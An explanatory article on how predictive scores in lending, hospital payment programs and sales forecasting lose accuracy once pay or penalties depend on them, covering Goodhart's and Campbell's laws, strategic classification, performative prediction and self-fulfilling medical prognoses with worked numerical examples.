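# When an AI's probability estimate becomes an organizational target

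## How a probability estimate comes to decide pay and resources

A predictive model uses an organization's records on a case to estimate what will happen next, such as whether a borrower will default, a discharged patient will be back in the hospital within a month, or a customer will sign the contract. A *score* is the model's estimate for one loan, patient or deal. It is usually a probability, though some models estimate an expected cost instead. The *inputs* are the pieces of information the model uses, such as an income, a diagnosis or the stage a sale has reached. Once somebody's pay, penalty, budget or staffing depends on a score, the score is a *target*, and the people who supply its inputs stand to gain from a particular score.

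Lenders have long used such estimates. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennessy) traces the prediction of corporate default from accounting ratios back to work by Altman in 1968. Many hospitals now use predictive models too. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States had predictive AI built into their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The 71% figure comes from a survey that about half of the hospitals answered, weighted to correct for the missing ones, and it includes older statistical methods as well as machine learning. Among hospitals that belong to a larger system, 86% use such models, compared with 37% of independent ones. More than nine in ten hospitals with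 these models use them to predict how inpatients will fare. The fastest-growing use is billing, which rose from 36% of these hospitals to 61% in a year.

Many of these hospital scores only guide care. For example, a nurse who sees a high readmission risk books a follow-up call, and nobody's pay changes. A score becomes a target when someone attaches a payment rule to it.

### How a model learns from past cases

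A lender builds a default model from past loans. For each loan, it has the inputs as they stood at application and a record of whether the loan was repaid, and it looks for the rule that best connects the two. The simplest version, which Gamba and Hennessy use, has one input, x, and gives the probability of repayment as F(a + bx). The function F converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A common choice is the logistic function, F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The lender sets the constants a and b to the values that make the repayments and defaults in its files most probable.

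Suppose x is monthly income in thousands of euros and the old loans give a = 1 and b = 0.7. A borrower who earns 2,000 euros then has a repayment probability of F(2.4), about 91.7%, which is a default score of 8.3%. At 3,000 euros the default score is 4.3%. Modern machine learning replaces the straight line a + bx with a far more flexible function and may use hundreds of inputs, but the procedure is much the same and has the same weakness. The model uses whatever number is in the income field, so if somebody types 3,000 for a borrower who earns 2,000, the default score is 4.3% instead of 8.3%.

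Predicting new loans from old ones also assumes that borrowers' incentives haven't changed. Gamba and Hennessy start from a past group of borrowers who had no reason to distort their data, because no model was setting their interest rates. A model sets the next group's rates, which gives those borrowers a reason to distort theirs.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's scores can be accurate in calibration, in ranking, or in both. *Calibration* is agreement between estimated and observed rates. Among 1,000 loans that each have a default score of 5%, about 50 should default if the model is well calibrated at that level. If 100 default, the scores are half the observed rate, though the model may still have ranked the borrowers sensibly.

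The cost of such an error is easy to work out. In Gamba and Hennessy's setting the lender must expect to earn just the risk-free rate r on each loan, so it picks the interest rate ρ that satisfies

1 + r = p(1 + ρ) + (1 − p)l,

where p is the estimated probability of repayment and l is the share of the loan the lender recovers after a default. With r at 3% and l at 0.4, a borrower with a default score of 10% pays 10% interest, and one with a score of 5% pays about 6.3%. (Borrowers, too, gain from a better number.) If the lender charges 6.3% to people who in fact default 10% of the time, it gets back 99.7 cents for each euro it lends, where it had counted on 103.

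*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks cases by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, which medical researchers often call the C-statistic. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happened had a higher score than a randomly chosen case where it did not. For example, a lender might have two loans that defaulted, with scores of 20% and 6%, and three good loans, with scores of 10%, 4% and 2%. There are six ways to pair a defaulted loan with a good one. The loan at 20% outranks all three good loans, and the loan at 6% outranks two. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

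Doubling all five scores would leave the AUC at 0.83 but make the scores poorly calibrated. If a bank gave every applicant a score of 5% and 5% of them defaulted, the scores would be calibrated overall, but their AUC would be 0.5. Which problem matters more depends on how the organization uses the scores. Correct ranking is enough to choose the hundred patients who most need a phone call, but setting interest rates or penalties and forecasting revenue also require accurate probabilities.

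### The loan officer's bonus

The steps from a borrower's data to a loan officer's pay are unusually well documented at one large European bank. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) analyzes 242,011 consumer loan applications there between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank gave each applicant an internal rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), in effect a default estimate sorted into grades. The rating combined five scores: an external credit score similar to the American FICO score, a socio-demographic score based on facts such as age and sex, a score for any savings account at the bank, a score for any existing loan there, and a financial score based on income, expenses, assets and liabilities.

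The loan officer typed in the data and requested the rating. Until the end of 2008, the system automatically rejected any application with a rating worse than 14, which is comparable to a B on Standard & Poor's scale. From January 2009 the cut-off was 11, comparable to a BB. The officer could not overrule a rejection or cite the applicant's good character, so on paper judgment had no place in the decision. Officers had to archive documents such as a salary certificate with each loan they made. The bank's risk managers occasionally checked a random sample of these documents, but nobody checked each loan as the bank granted it.

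Officers earned a fixed salary plus a bonus of up to 25% of it, which grew with the volume and terms of the loans they generated. Defaults did not affect the bonus, and a separate portfolio unit took over each loan once it was on the books, so officers had no further stake in whether customers repaid. Each successful application brought a fee, which was somewhat larger when the rating was better. The fee was about twenty times as large as the extra amount for a rating one notch better, so the officer's main incentive was to get the application approved. At least once a week, the bank also compiled lists ranking individual officers.

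The officer therefore supplied the inputs, gained from a low estimate of risk, and bore none of the loss if the estimate was wrong, a combination that is rarely so clear in other schemes.

### Hospitals and health plans

Medicare, the US federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, cuts its payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often. Since October 2012, its *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* has compared hospitals on unplanned readmissions within 30 days. The program now covers six conditions and procedures: heart attack, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, heart failure, pneumonia, coronary bypass surgery, and elective hip or knee replacement. The cut can reach 3% and applies to the base payments for all of a hospital's traditional Medicare admissions, not only those for the six groups, so a hospital with $100 million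 in such payments could lose up to $3 million.

A raw count of readmissions would penalize hospitals that take sicker patients, so CMS adjusts for risk. A model estimates how likely each patient was to return, given age and recorded illnesses, and the sum of these estimates is the expected number of readmissions. In simplified form, the measure is the ratio of actual to expected readmissions. If the model expects 60 of 300 heart failure patients to return and 66 do, the ratio is 1.10, and the hospital looks worse than average. If the same patients' records had listed more chronic illness, the model might have expected 68, and the same 66 returns would give a ratio of 0.97. Since fiscal 2019, CMS has compared each hospital with others that treat a similar share of patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

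The six measures use Medicare claims, the bills that hospitals themselves file, according to IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS Top 10 List*, a hospital association's summary of the current payment rules. Doctors write down diagnoses, and the hospital's coding staff turn them into the standard codes on the bill. Hospitals get 30 days to query the penalty calculation, but they may not correct the underlying claims or add new ones at that point. The penalties are also based on old records. Those for fiscal 2026 reflect discharges from July 2021 to June 2024, according to *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026* in Becker's Hospital Review. About 70% of hospitals faced a penalty below 1% that year, so a typical hospital loses much less than the 3% maximum.

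Medicare makes a similar comparison for deaths within 30 days, under a separate program that raises or lowers hospital payments. A hospital also gains under this program when the model's predicted number of deaths among its patients rises and the actual number stays the same.

Medicare pays Medicare Advantage plans, the private health plans that cover many Medicare members, according to predicted cost rather than a probability. Each month a plan receives a base rate for each member multiplied by the member's risk score, which estimates the member's cost relative to an average set at 1.0. A score of 1.3 means an expected cost 30% above average. As with a probability estimate, a model fitted to past patients produces the score, using age, sex and recorded diagnoses, and the plan helps collect those diagnoses. With a base rate of $1,000 a month, one more diagnosis that adds 0.2 to a member's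 score brings the plan another $200 a month. The score is well calibrated when expected costs match actual costs. The AUC applies only to events that happen or do not, so analysts usually measure discrimination by how much of the variation in cost the score explains.

### The sales forecast

Companies that sell to other companies keep their open deals, called the *pipeline*, in a customer database, and many assign each deal a probability of closing. Methods vary between firms because no regulator prescribes one. In older systems, the probability may depend only on the deal's stage, for example 20% after a first meeting and 60% once the customer has a written proposal. A model trained on past deals can also use the deal's size and age, the expected closing date, and the record of calls and emails. The software logs some of this information automatically, but much of it, especially the stage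 and closing date, comes from the salesperson.

A company can forecast revenue by multiplying each deal's value by its probability and adding up the results. A $100,000 deal at 60%, a $200,000 deal at 10% and a $50,000 deal at 20% give a forecast of $90,000, although no combination of wins and losses would bring in exactly that amount. With hundreds of deals, the total becomes informative, provided the probabilities are calibrated. Managers use it to decide how many people to hire, which deals should get help from specialists, and how high to set next year's quotas, the sales targets on which commissions often depend.

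Incentives to raise or lower an estimate are less predictable in sales than in lending. A salesperson with a thin pipeline may want high probabilities, to reassure the manager or to get a specialist assigned to a deal. One who expects the forecast to affect a quota may prefer low ones. A sales manager with budget and headcount to defend may also want higher or lower numbers. People may therefore skew the inputs in different directions, and the errors can partly cancel in the total while individual scores get worse.

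### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s, when the measures in question were money supplies and school test results. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, recalls in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that central banks had begun to use monetary targets, and that each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far shown the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975, he writes, many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen. He also describes the law as a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation. The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies the first reference to the law as Goodhart's paper *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, from a conference it held in Sydney in July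 1975.

Goodhart (2006) repeats the wording that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". This concerns a relation between two quantities when an authority tries to use one to control the other. Goodhart has been modest about its reach, remarking in *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?* (2007) that the credit for having undermined monetarism this way came "without much justification". Most people quote a broader, later paraphrase, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, attributes this version to Keith Hoskin, and Goodhart's entry cites a similar sentence by Marilyn Strathern from 1997.

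In the mid-1970s Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programs, proposed what he called "pessimistic laws". He argued that the more an organization uses a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His own example was the achievement test, which is a fair indicator under ordinary teaching. Once the purpose of the lessons is to produce good results, the test loses its value as an indicator and the lessons get worse too.

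Manheim says Campbell was looking at how people exploit a metric, and Goodhart at how an inference about a system fails when the rules change. A credit score is open to both problems. In Goodhart's terms, the link between recorded income and repayment is a statistical regularity, and a cut-off tied to a bonus puts pressure on it for control purposes. In Campbell's terms, recorded income is an indicator entered by someone with an interest in the result, and lending is the process that may suffer. Goodhart's entry adds that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they met it, so they may be lenient about manipulation. A sales director with a favorable forecast is in the same position.

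Goodhart later applied his law to prediction models. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyzes models that are trained on clean data but then used on subjects who can alter the inputs with some effort or expense. One of its results is that standard cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back past data, fails to detect the resulting bias, because the held-back data also comes from before anyone had a reason to change an entry.

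## Why a targeted score should lose accuracy, and what losing accuracy means

The conclusion that a score gets worse once it becomes a target depends on four premises:

1. Staff can change the inputs that the model uses.
2. They gain by changing them.
3. The change does not alter the outcome that the score predicts.
4. Nobody corrects the score for the change.

If all four are true, the cases at a given score include some that belong there and some that staff have moved there, so the score predicts the outcome less well than before. The argument also assumes that the input was informative to begin with. Gamba and Hennessy prove for credit models that if an input had no relation to repayment in the clean data, the fitted model stays the same however much borrowers inflate that input.

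Any of the premises can fail, and each of the usual remedies works by making one of them fail. Staff may not control an input. A loan officer who types in an applicant's income can't change a credit score from an outside agency, and checking every salary certificate removes much of the officer's control over income too.

The gain from manipulating a score may be too small to justify the effort. In Gamba and Hennessy's model, a borrower inflates income only if the saving in interest outweighs a private disincentive. For a loan officer, that disincentive might be the effort, the fear of an audit or a bad conscience. An employer can strengthen it with more audits, or remove the gain by paying the bonus for something else.

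Sometimes changing an input also changes the outcome. A salesperson who moves a deal to the proposal stage by writing a good proposal raises both the score and the chance of a sale. A target poses little risk when people can change the score's inputs only by doing useful work, but such inputs are scarce.

Finally, someone may correct for the change. In the earlier lending example, the repayment probability was F(1 + 0.7x), with x the monthly income in thousands of euros. Suppose every borrower now inflates their monthly income by 500 euros. The old model overestimates everyone's probability of repaying. If the lender refits it on these borrowers, the slope stays at 0.7 and the constant drops from 1 to 0.65, since 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. In this example, the correction makes each borrower's probability exactly right again because everyone adds the same amount. Gamba and Hennessy show that this can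 be a stable state if income matters enough for repayment. It is wasteful, because borrowers inflate their incomes only to avoid looking 500 euros poorer than they are.

### Is the entry true, and does the change alter the outcome?

Whether a changed input counts as gaming depends on whether the new entry is true and whether the change alters the outcome. If the outcome gets better, the change is a real improvement, whatever the motive. If the outcome stays the same and the entry is false, as with an invented income, the change is gaming. True entries that leave the outcome the same are harder to classify.

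Suppose a loan officer enters an income of 2,000 euros for a borrower who earns 3,000, then notices the slip and corrects it. The borrower is no more likely to repay, but the score is now more accurate because the lender fitted the model to accurate incomes. This correction isn't gaming, but it can become gaming if the officer rechecks only the applications that the system rejects. If a hundred random slips are half too high and half too low, the officer will tend to correct the incomes that are too low and miss the ones that are too high. Each correction is true, but the remaining errors will mostly make borrowers look safer than they are.

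A borrower who pays off a credit card the day before the lender looks, and runs the balance up again a week later, also produces a true entry, because the balance really was zero that day. But the model's low risk estimate for people with empty cards comes from borrowers who usually keep them empty. This borrower's finances are as tight as before, so the payment counts as gaming. Paying the card down over a year out of earnings would have been a real improvement. A lender can't tell the two cases apart from a single day's balance, but largely can from a twelve-month average.

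Similarly, a company may notice that deals with many calls tend to close and include the number of calls in its model. A salesperson who has nothing to discuss then calls a customer to raise the score. The log records the call accurately, but the deal is no more likely to close, and may be less likely if the call annoys the customer. In Manheim's classroom example, a teacher sees that students who ask questions learn more and starts grading them on how many they ask. Students will probably ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning.

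Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn the question about outcomes into a formal definition. They treat a changed input as an intervention in a causal model. If it moves the prediction but not the outcome, it is gaming, and if it moves both, it is improvement. To judge a whole scoring rule f, they compare the average outcome Y after people have responded to the rule with the average before:

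I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people more skilled, applicants who respond to the rule become better engineers, but if skilled people simply contribute more, applicants will add contributions without becoming better engineers. The correlation in the company's records could be the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reliably encourage improvement is as hard as working out which variables cause which, so an organization generally can't tell from the records it used to build the model whether a rule will encourage improvement or gaming.

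The decision-maker can still learn from how people respond to the score. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) treats these responses as a kind of experiment. When people change an input and the outcome changes too, the decision-maker learns that the input affects the outcome.

The classical theory makes the most pessimistic assumption about such responses, which is that none of the inputs causes the outcome, as *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) explains. Income does help people repay loans, but the assumption fits a loan officer who changes only the record of income, because entering a larger number doesn't help the borrower repay. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) makes a much more generous assumption, that someone who moves an input to a new value acquires the chance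 of success that goes with that value. A borrower who keeps a credit card paid off for a year is close to the generous case, and one who pays it off for a day is close to the pessimistic one.

Calling behavior "gaming" also judges it from the organization's point of view. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this and cite others who argue that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule treats them.

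### True entries that the model has not seen before

Suppose a hospital used to leave mild diabetes off its patients' records and now includes it. Each new entry is true, and no patient's health changes. Whether the score becomes more or less accurate depends on what other hospitals recorded in the data used to build the model.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 heart failure patients, 200 have severe diabetes, 200 have mild diabetes and 600 have none. Their true readmission rates are 30%, 22% and 20%, so 224 patients return. If hospitals recorded only severe diabetes in the years covered by the training data, the model learns a rate of 30% for patients with recorded diabetes and 20.5% for everyone else, including the mild cases. For a hospital that still records this way, the model predicts 60 + 164 = 224 readmissions. The ratio of actual to expected readmissions is 1.00, which is correct.

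Now suppose the hospital records the mild cases too. The model treats all 400 diabetic patients as severe and predicts 120 + 123 = 243 readmissions. The same 224 patients return, so the ratio falls to 0.92 and the hospital looks 8% better than it is. The distortion is the same size whether managers added the diagnoses to improve the score, which is gaming even though the entries are true, or doctors added them to give better care, which is not gaming.

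If the hospitals behind the training data had always recorded mild diabetes, the conclusion would reverse. A hospital that omitted it would have made its patients look too healthy, and the fuller record would correct that error. Even a true entry helps the model only if it means what the same entry meant in the training data.

Medical statisticians call this problem measurement heterogeneity, and it can arise even when nobody has an incentive to change the measurements. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, give the example of high blood pressure, which one study may define as a reading of 140/90 or more and another as taking medication for it. They also point out that a model can change how doctors measure. Once doctors know that a model uses body weight, they may weigh the patients they worry about, even though the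 developers relied on weights that patients reported themselves. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, propose a method that a hospital can use to try to estimate the loss of accuracy in advance when people will record an input differently in practice than in the studies that tested the model.

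### Lost calibration and lost discrimination

Whether anyone can repair an inaccurate score depends on which kind of accuracy it has lost. Suppose 500 loans each have a true default risk of 4% and another 500 each have a risk of 8%. On average, 20 loans in the first group and 40 in the second will default. A model that scores every loan correctly has an AUC of only 0.59, because the two risks are so close that chance largely determines which loans default. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen loan that defaults has a higher score than a randomly chosen loan that doesn't, with ties counted as half.

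Suppose first that every score comes out at half its proper value, 2% or 4%. The lender expects 30 defaults and gets 60, but the ranking of borrowers is unchanged, and doubling the scores corrects them.

Suppose instead that staff enter half of the riskier loans so that they score 4%. Now 750 loans have that score, and 40 of them default (20 of the 500 safer loans and 20 of the 250 disguised ones), or 5.3%. The 250 loans that still score 8% default at 8%. The lender can recalibrate the scores by relabeling the 4% class as 5.3%. But relabeling can't separate the 250 disguised loans from the 500 safer ones, because the model gives them all the same score.

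| | Correct scores | Every score halved | Half of the 8% loans entered as 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults expected | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Defaults that occur | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| AUC | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Average squared error (in squared percentage points) | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Squared error left after rescaling | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |

The last two rows follow Frankel and Kartik (2019). *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* divides the total error into misallocation, which comes from using the available information badly, and information loss, which remains even when someone uses the information as well as possible. Halving all the scores causes more error at first, but all of it is misallocation. With the disguised loans, two thirds of the error is information loss.

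Relabeling the class also moves the cost to the safer borrowers. Under the pricing formula from the first section, with a risk-free rate of 3% and 40% recovered after a default, all 750 borrowers would pay about 6.5% interest. Those with a true risk of 4% should pay 5.6%, and those whose higher risk was disguised should pay 8.5%. The lender breaks even again because the first group's overpayment covers the second group's underpayment.

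Hospitals run into the same limit when they adjust a model to a new group of patients. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* explains that its adjustments keep patients in the same order of risk, so they can't improve discrimination.

The difference between a repairable and an unrepairable score therefore turns largely on whether everyone inflates alike. Frankel and Kartik describe the entry that a decision-maker sees as

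x = η + mβγ,

where η is what the entry would have been without any incentive, β is the weight the rule puts on the entry, m is how easy the entry is to manipulate, and γ is the person's gaming ability. If γ is the same for everyone, the last term is a constant that the decision-maker can subtract. If it varies, a high entry may mean a good case or a skilled gamer. With full weight on the entry (β = 1), m = 1, and η and γ unrelated and equally spread out, the entry explains only half of the variation in η. In a companion paper, Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, show that higher stakes make people's actions more revealing about their gaming ability and less revealing about the trait that the observer cares about.

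Borrowers are unlikely to all game a credit score equally. The riskiest borrowers, whom the lender most needs to identify, have the strongest incentive to inflate their scores because a better score saves them the most interest. In the model with F(1 + 0.7x), adding 500 euros to an income of 2,000 lowers the interest rate from about 8.7% to 7.0%, while adding it to an income of 4,000 lowers the rate only from 4.4% to 4.0%. Gamba and Hennessy prove this result in general for the usual types of credit model.

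A fall in accuracy is poor evidence of gaming by itself. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in clinical use at a large healthcare organization, all without retraining. Calibration drifted in all four, often before any change in discrimination was detectable. The drift was more closely associated with changes in whether and when data arrived than with changes in the patients. Late data can come from a new laboratory schedule as easily as from a bonus scheme. Discrimination can also fall because a score is helping patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that if doctors use a score to treat high-risk patients well, fewer of those patients have the bad outcome, and the score seems to rank patients less accurately. To show gaming, an investigator needs evidence about the entries, such as who changed them,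 when, and in which direction.

### Gaming among the variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers more than dishonest data entry. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a measure and a goal can break down once somebody optimizes for the measure.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because the measure is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the best-scoring cases also favors those that the noise makes look better than they are. A lender who picks the fifty safest-looking loans out of a thousand will pick some whose scores are too low, even if everyone is honest. Calibration limits this problem, because loans that score 2% still default 2% of the time if the scores are right on average at that level.

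*Extremal* Goodhart concerns unusual values. A model fitted to borrowers who earn between 1,000 and 6,000 euros a month may be badly wrong about someone who earns 40,000, because the relation between income and repayment could be different at that income.

In *causal* Goodhart, the person in charge breaks the link between the measure and the goal by acting on the measure. For example, a bank might notice that customers with savings accounts rarely default, and open an account for every applicant. Having an account then no longer distinguishes careful savers from anyone else.

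*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own, so it covers staff gaming. Manheim and Garrabrant call an adversarial case a "cobra effect" when the person in charge creates the incentive, after a supposed bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A bonus tied to a score fits this description well. The officer's act may look exactly like the causal variant, since both involve setting a measure directly without affecting the goal, but the two differ in who does it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades, which they class as causal if the teacher is the one trying to achieve the goal and as adversarial if the teacher is responding to someone else's incentive.

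The adversarial variant also covers more than gaming as defined here. An officer can weaken a score without changing any entry, by seeking out applicants who look better on paper than they are. Checking entries against documents would not reveal this.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post in an online discussion forum, argues that the classification's regressional variant isn't really Goodhart's law, because a measure that was always imperfect has not become any worse. It also calls the adversarial variant too broad. Manheim replied that the paper had already described that variant as less clear than the others and in need of more work. The first objection is useful when a score becomes a target. A lender who finds that the best-looking loans perform worse than expected should check whether they also did so before the bonus existed, and only then suspect the staff.

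The harm from selecting on a gamed score also depends on the size of the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large gaps occur. If many loan officers each round an income up by a few percent, a lender who approves only the best-scoring applications still gets mostly good loans. If a few officers invent whole incomes, their applications go to the top of the list, and a stricter cut-off can increase their share of the approved loans.

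## Predictions that change their own outcomes

A score can also mislead when nobody alters the data. Suppose a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk. The higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) uses this example to introduce the concept in its title, where decisions based on a prediction influence the outcome being predicted.

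The "performative" in "performative prediction" comes from the philosophy of language, where an utterance is performative if saying it does something, as when a person apologizes by saying "I apologize". Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that performative prediction covers more cases than Goodhart's law because it can happen without manipulation. For example, if a navigation app sends everyone leaving a concert down the fastest road, the road fills up and stops being the fastest.

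### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary training assumes that future cases will resemble the training data whichever model the organization picks. Perdomo and colleagues let the cases depend on the model. They write θ for the model's parameters, such as the constants a and b in the repayment formula, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases, inputs and outcomes together, that arises once an organization uses θ. The function D is the *distribution map*. A loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how far the model's score was from what happened in case Z. With squared loss, for example, a score of 30% for a deal that closes costs (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The *performative risk* is a model's expected loss on the data that its own use causes:

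PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data it causes, no other model has a lower expected loss, so refitting on those data would return the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. The test for optimality is harder to pass because it evaluates each rival on the data that rival would cause.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to sales. Suppose half of a company's deals come from referrals and half from cold calls. Without scores, 70% of the referrals and 30% of the cold calls close. Once salespeople see scores, they put more effort into the promising deals and less into the others. Suppose this raises a deal's chance of closing by a fifth of a percentage point for each point its score is above 50%, and lowers it by the same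 amount for each point below.

A model fitted to the old records gives the two groups of deals 70% and 30% chances of closing, but with that model in use they close at 74% and 26%. A model that gives 75% and 25% is stable, because the deals then close at exactly those rates. The optimal model gives 83.3% and 16.7%, but the deals then close at 76.7% and 23.3%. Its scores are off by nearly seven points, yet its average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable model. This is because the exaggerated scores widen the gap between the two groups, and outcomes are easier to predict when the chances are further from 50%. Half of all deals close under either model, so the company sells no more with the optimal one.

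In this example, the stable and optimal models differ more as the salespeople react more strongly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitably well-behaved losses, stable and optimal models lie close together when the model affects the data only mildly, and that under similar conditions repeated refitting converges to a stable model. An organization can confirm that a model is stable from the data that result from using it. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that confirming a model is optimal would require knowing what data every other model would have caused.

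The framework also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever the organization uses it. That is doubtful where staff are paid according to a score, because by the second year of a bonus scheme a loan officer has probably learned more about which entries get an application approved.

### Changed inputs, changed outcomes and missing outcomes

When people respond to a scoring rule, whether by gaming it or by really improving, its inputs change. Perdomo and colleagues treat such strategic responses as a special case of performative prediction. Patients can respond as well as staff. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a patient who exaggerates symptoms before discharge because high-risk patients get extra follow-up.

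The score changes outcomes when it redirects effort, money or care, as the bank's interest rate does. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes the distribution map as covering both the inputs and the chance of each outcome for given inputs, so the map includes this effect.

A decision based on a score can prevent anyone from observing the outcome the score predicted. For example, a bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid.

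### A worthless score that comes true

Suppose two deals each have a 30% chance of closing if the sales team divides its attention evenly. A model gives the first 45% and the second 15%, for reasons unrelated to either customer. The manager then assigns the product specialist and most of the team's time to the first deal. The extra support raises the first deal's chance to 45%, and neglect lowers the second's to 15%.

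Across 100 such pairs of deals, 45 of the high-scoring deals close and 15 of the low-scoring ones do. The scores are perfectly calibrated and their AUC is 0.68, although it would have been 0.5 if every deal had received the same support. The company closes 60 of the 200 deals, the same number it would have closed without the model. The salespeople who own the neglected deals lose commission because of scores that weren't based on any information about those deals.

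Forecasts of 15% for the first deal and 45% for the second would also have come true. So would 30% for both, since the manager would then have divided the support evenly. All three models are stable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one whose optimality nobody can refute with the data it causes. The worthless scores even have a lower performative risk than the honest ones, with an average squared error of 0.1875 against 0.21. A manager whose bonus depended on forecast accuracy would earn more by using the worthless model.

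### A good score that looks wrong

Suppose a hospital's model correctly estimates that the risk of readmission under ordinary care is 30% for 1,000 patients with kidney disease and 20% for 1,000 other patients. During the first week at home, nurses call every patient with a score of 30%, and the calls cut that group's readmission rate to 20%.

The model predicted 300 readmissions among the patients with kidney disease, but only 200 occur. Its AUC has fallen from 0.57 on past patients to 0.5 because patients with and without kidney disease now return at the same rate. An analyst who sees only these results might recommend withdrawing a model that helped prevent 100 readmissions. If the hospital instead refits the model on the new records, it will give everyone a score of 20%, as if kidney disease added no risk. If the nurses then stop calling, the rate for patients with kidney disease will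 go back up to 30%.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, warn of this effect in a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so a score refitted on those women's outcomes could seriously underestimate the risk. They also show why a stable score can be a bad one. For example, a patient's cardiovascular risk might be 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If a doctor treats in proportion to the score, a score of 30% might prompt half the full treatment, which brings the risk to 30%. The score is then accurate, but the patient gets milder treatment than a risk of 50% calls for.

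### Evidence from medicine and job training

Doctors' predictions offer some of the best data on self-fulfilling forecasts. When a patient is in a coma after cardiac arrest, doctors often withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, and the death seems to confirm the forecast. A model trained on these records would reproduce the doctors' pessimism. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,431 such patients at one US center who died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. Panels drawn from 38 experts estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 63.8% of cases at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% every expert on the panel did.

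The study is weaker evidence that many of these patients would have lived. The median estimate was below 1%, and all the experts put the chance at 10% or more in only 18 cases. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and nobody can check their estimates.

Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, avoided much of the problem by following 101 patients who were still comatose three days after the arrest and whose life support had continued for at least four weeks. Single warning signs were sometimes misleading. Of the 29 patients who were tested for certain eye reflexes and later did well, 5 had lacked them in the first week. But nobody with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome a year later. Combined signs therefore seem to help predict outcomes, and the withdrawal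 of treatment does not explain all of their apparent accuracy. The study excluded patients whose life support had ended early, so it cannot show what would have happened to them.

A forecast can keep people from learning whether it was right even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, and the patient would have died anyway, the forecast was right, but the recorded death isn't evidence of that.

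In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin (2025) discuss scores that estimate an unemployed person's risk of staying out of work. Their earlier analysis of Swiss administrative data found that high-risk workers were less likely to get places in the most effective training programs, although they stood to gain the most. A policy that withholds training from people with high scores would keep them unemployed and make the scores look accurate.

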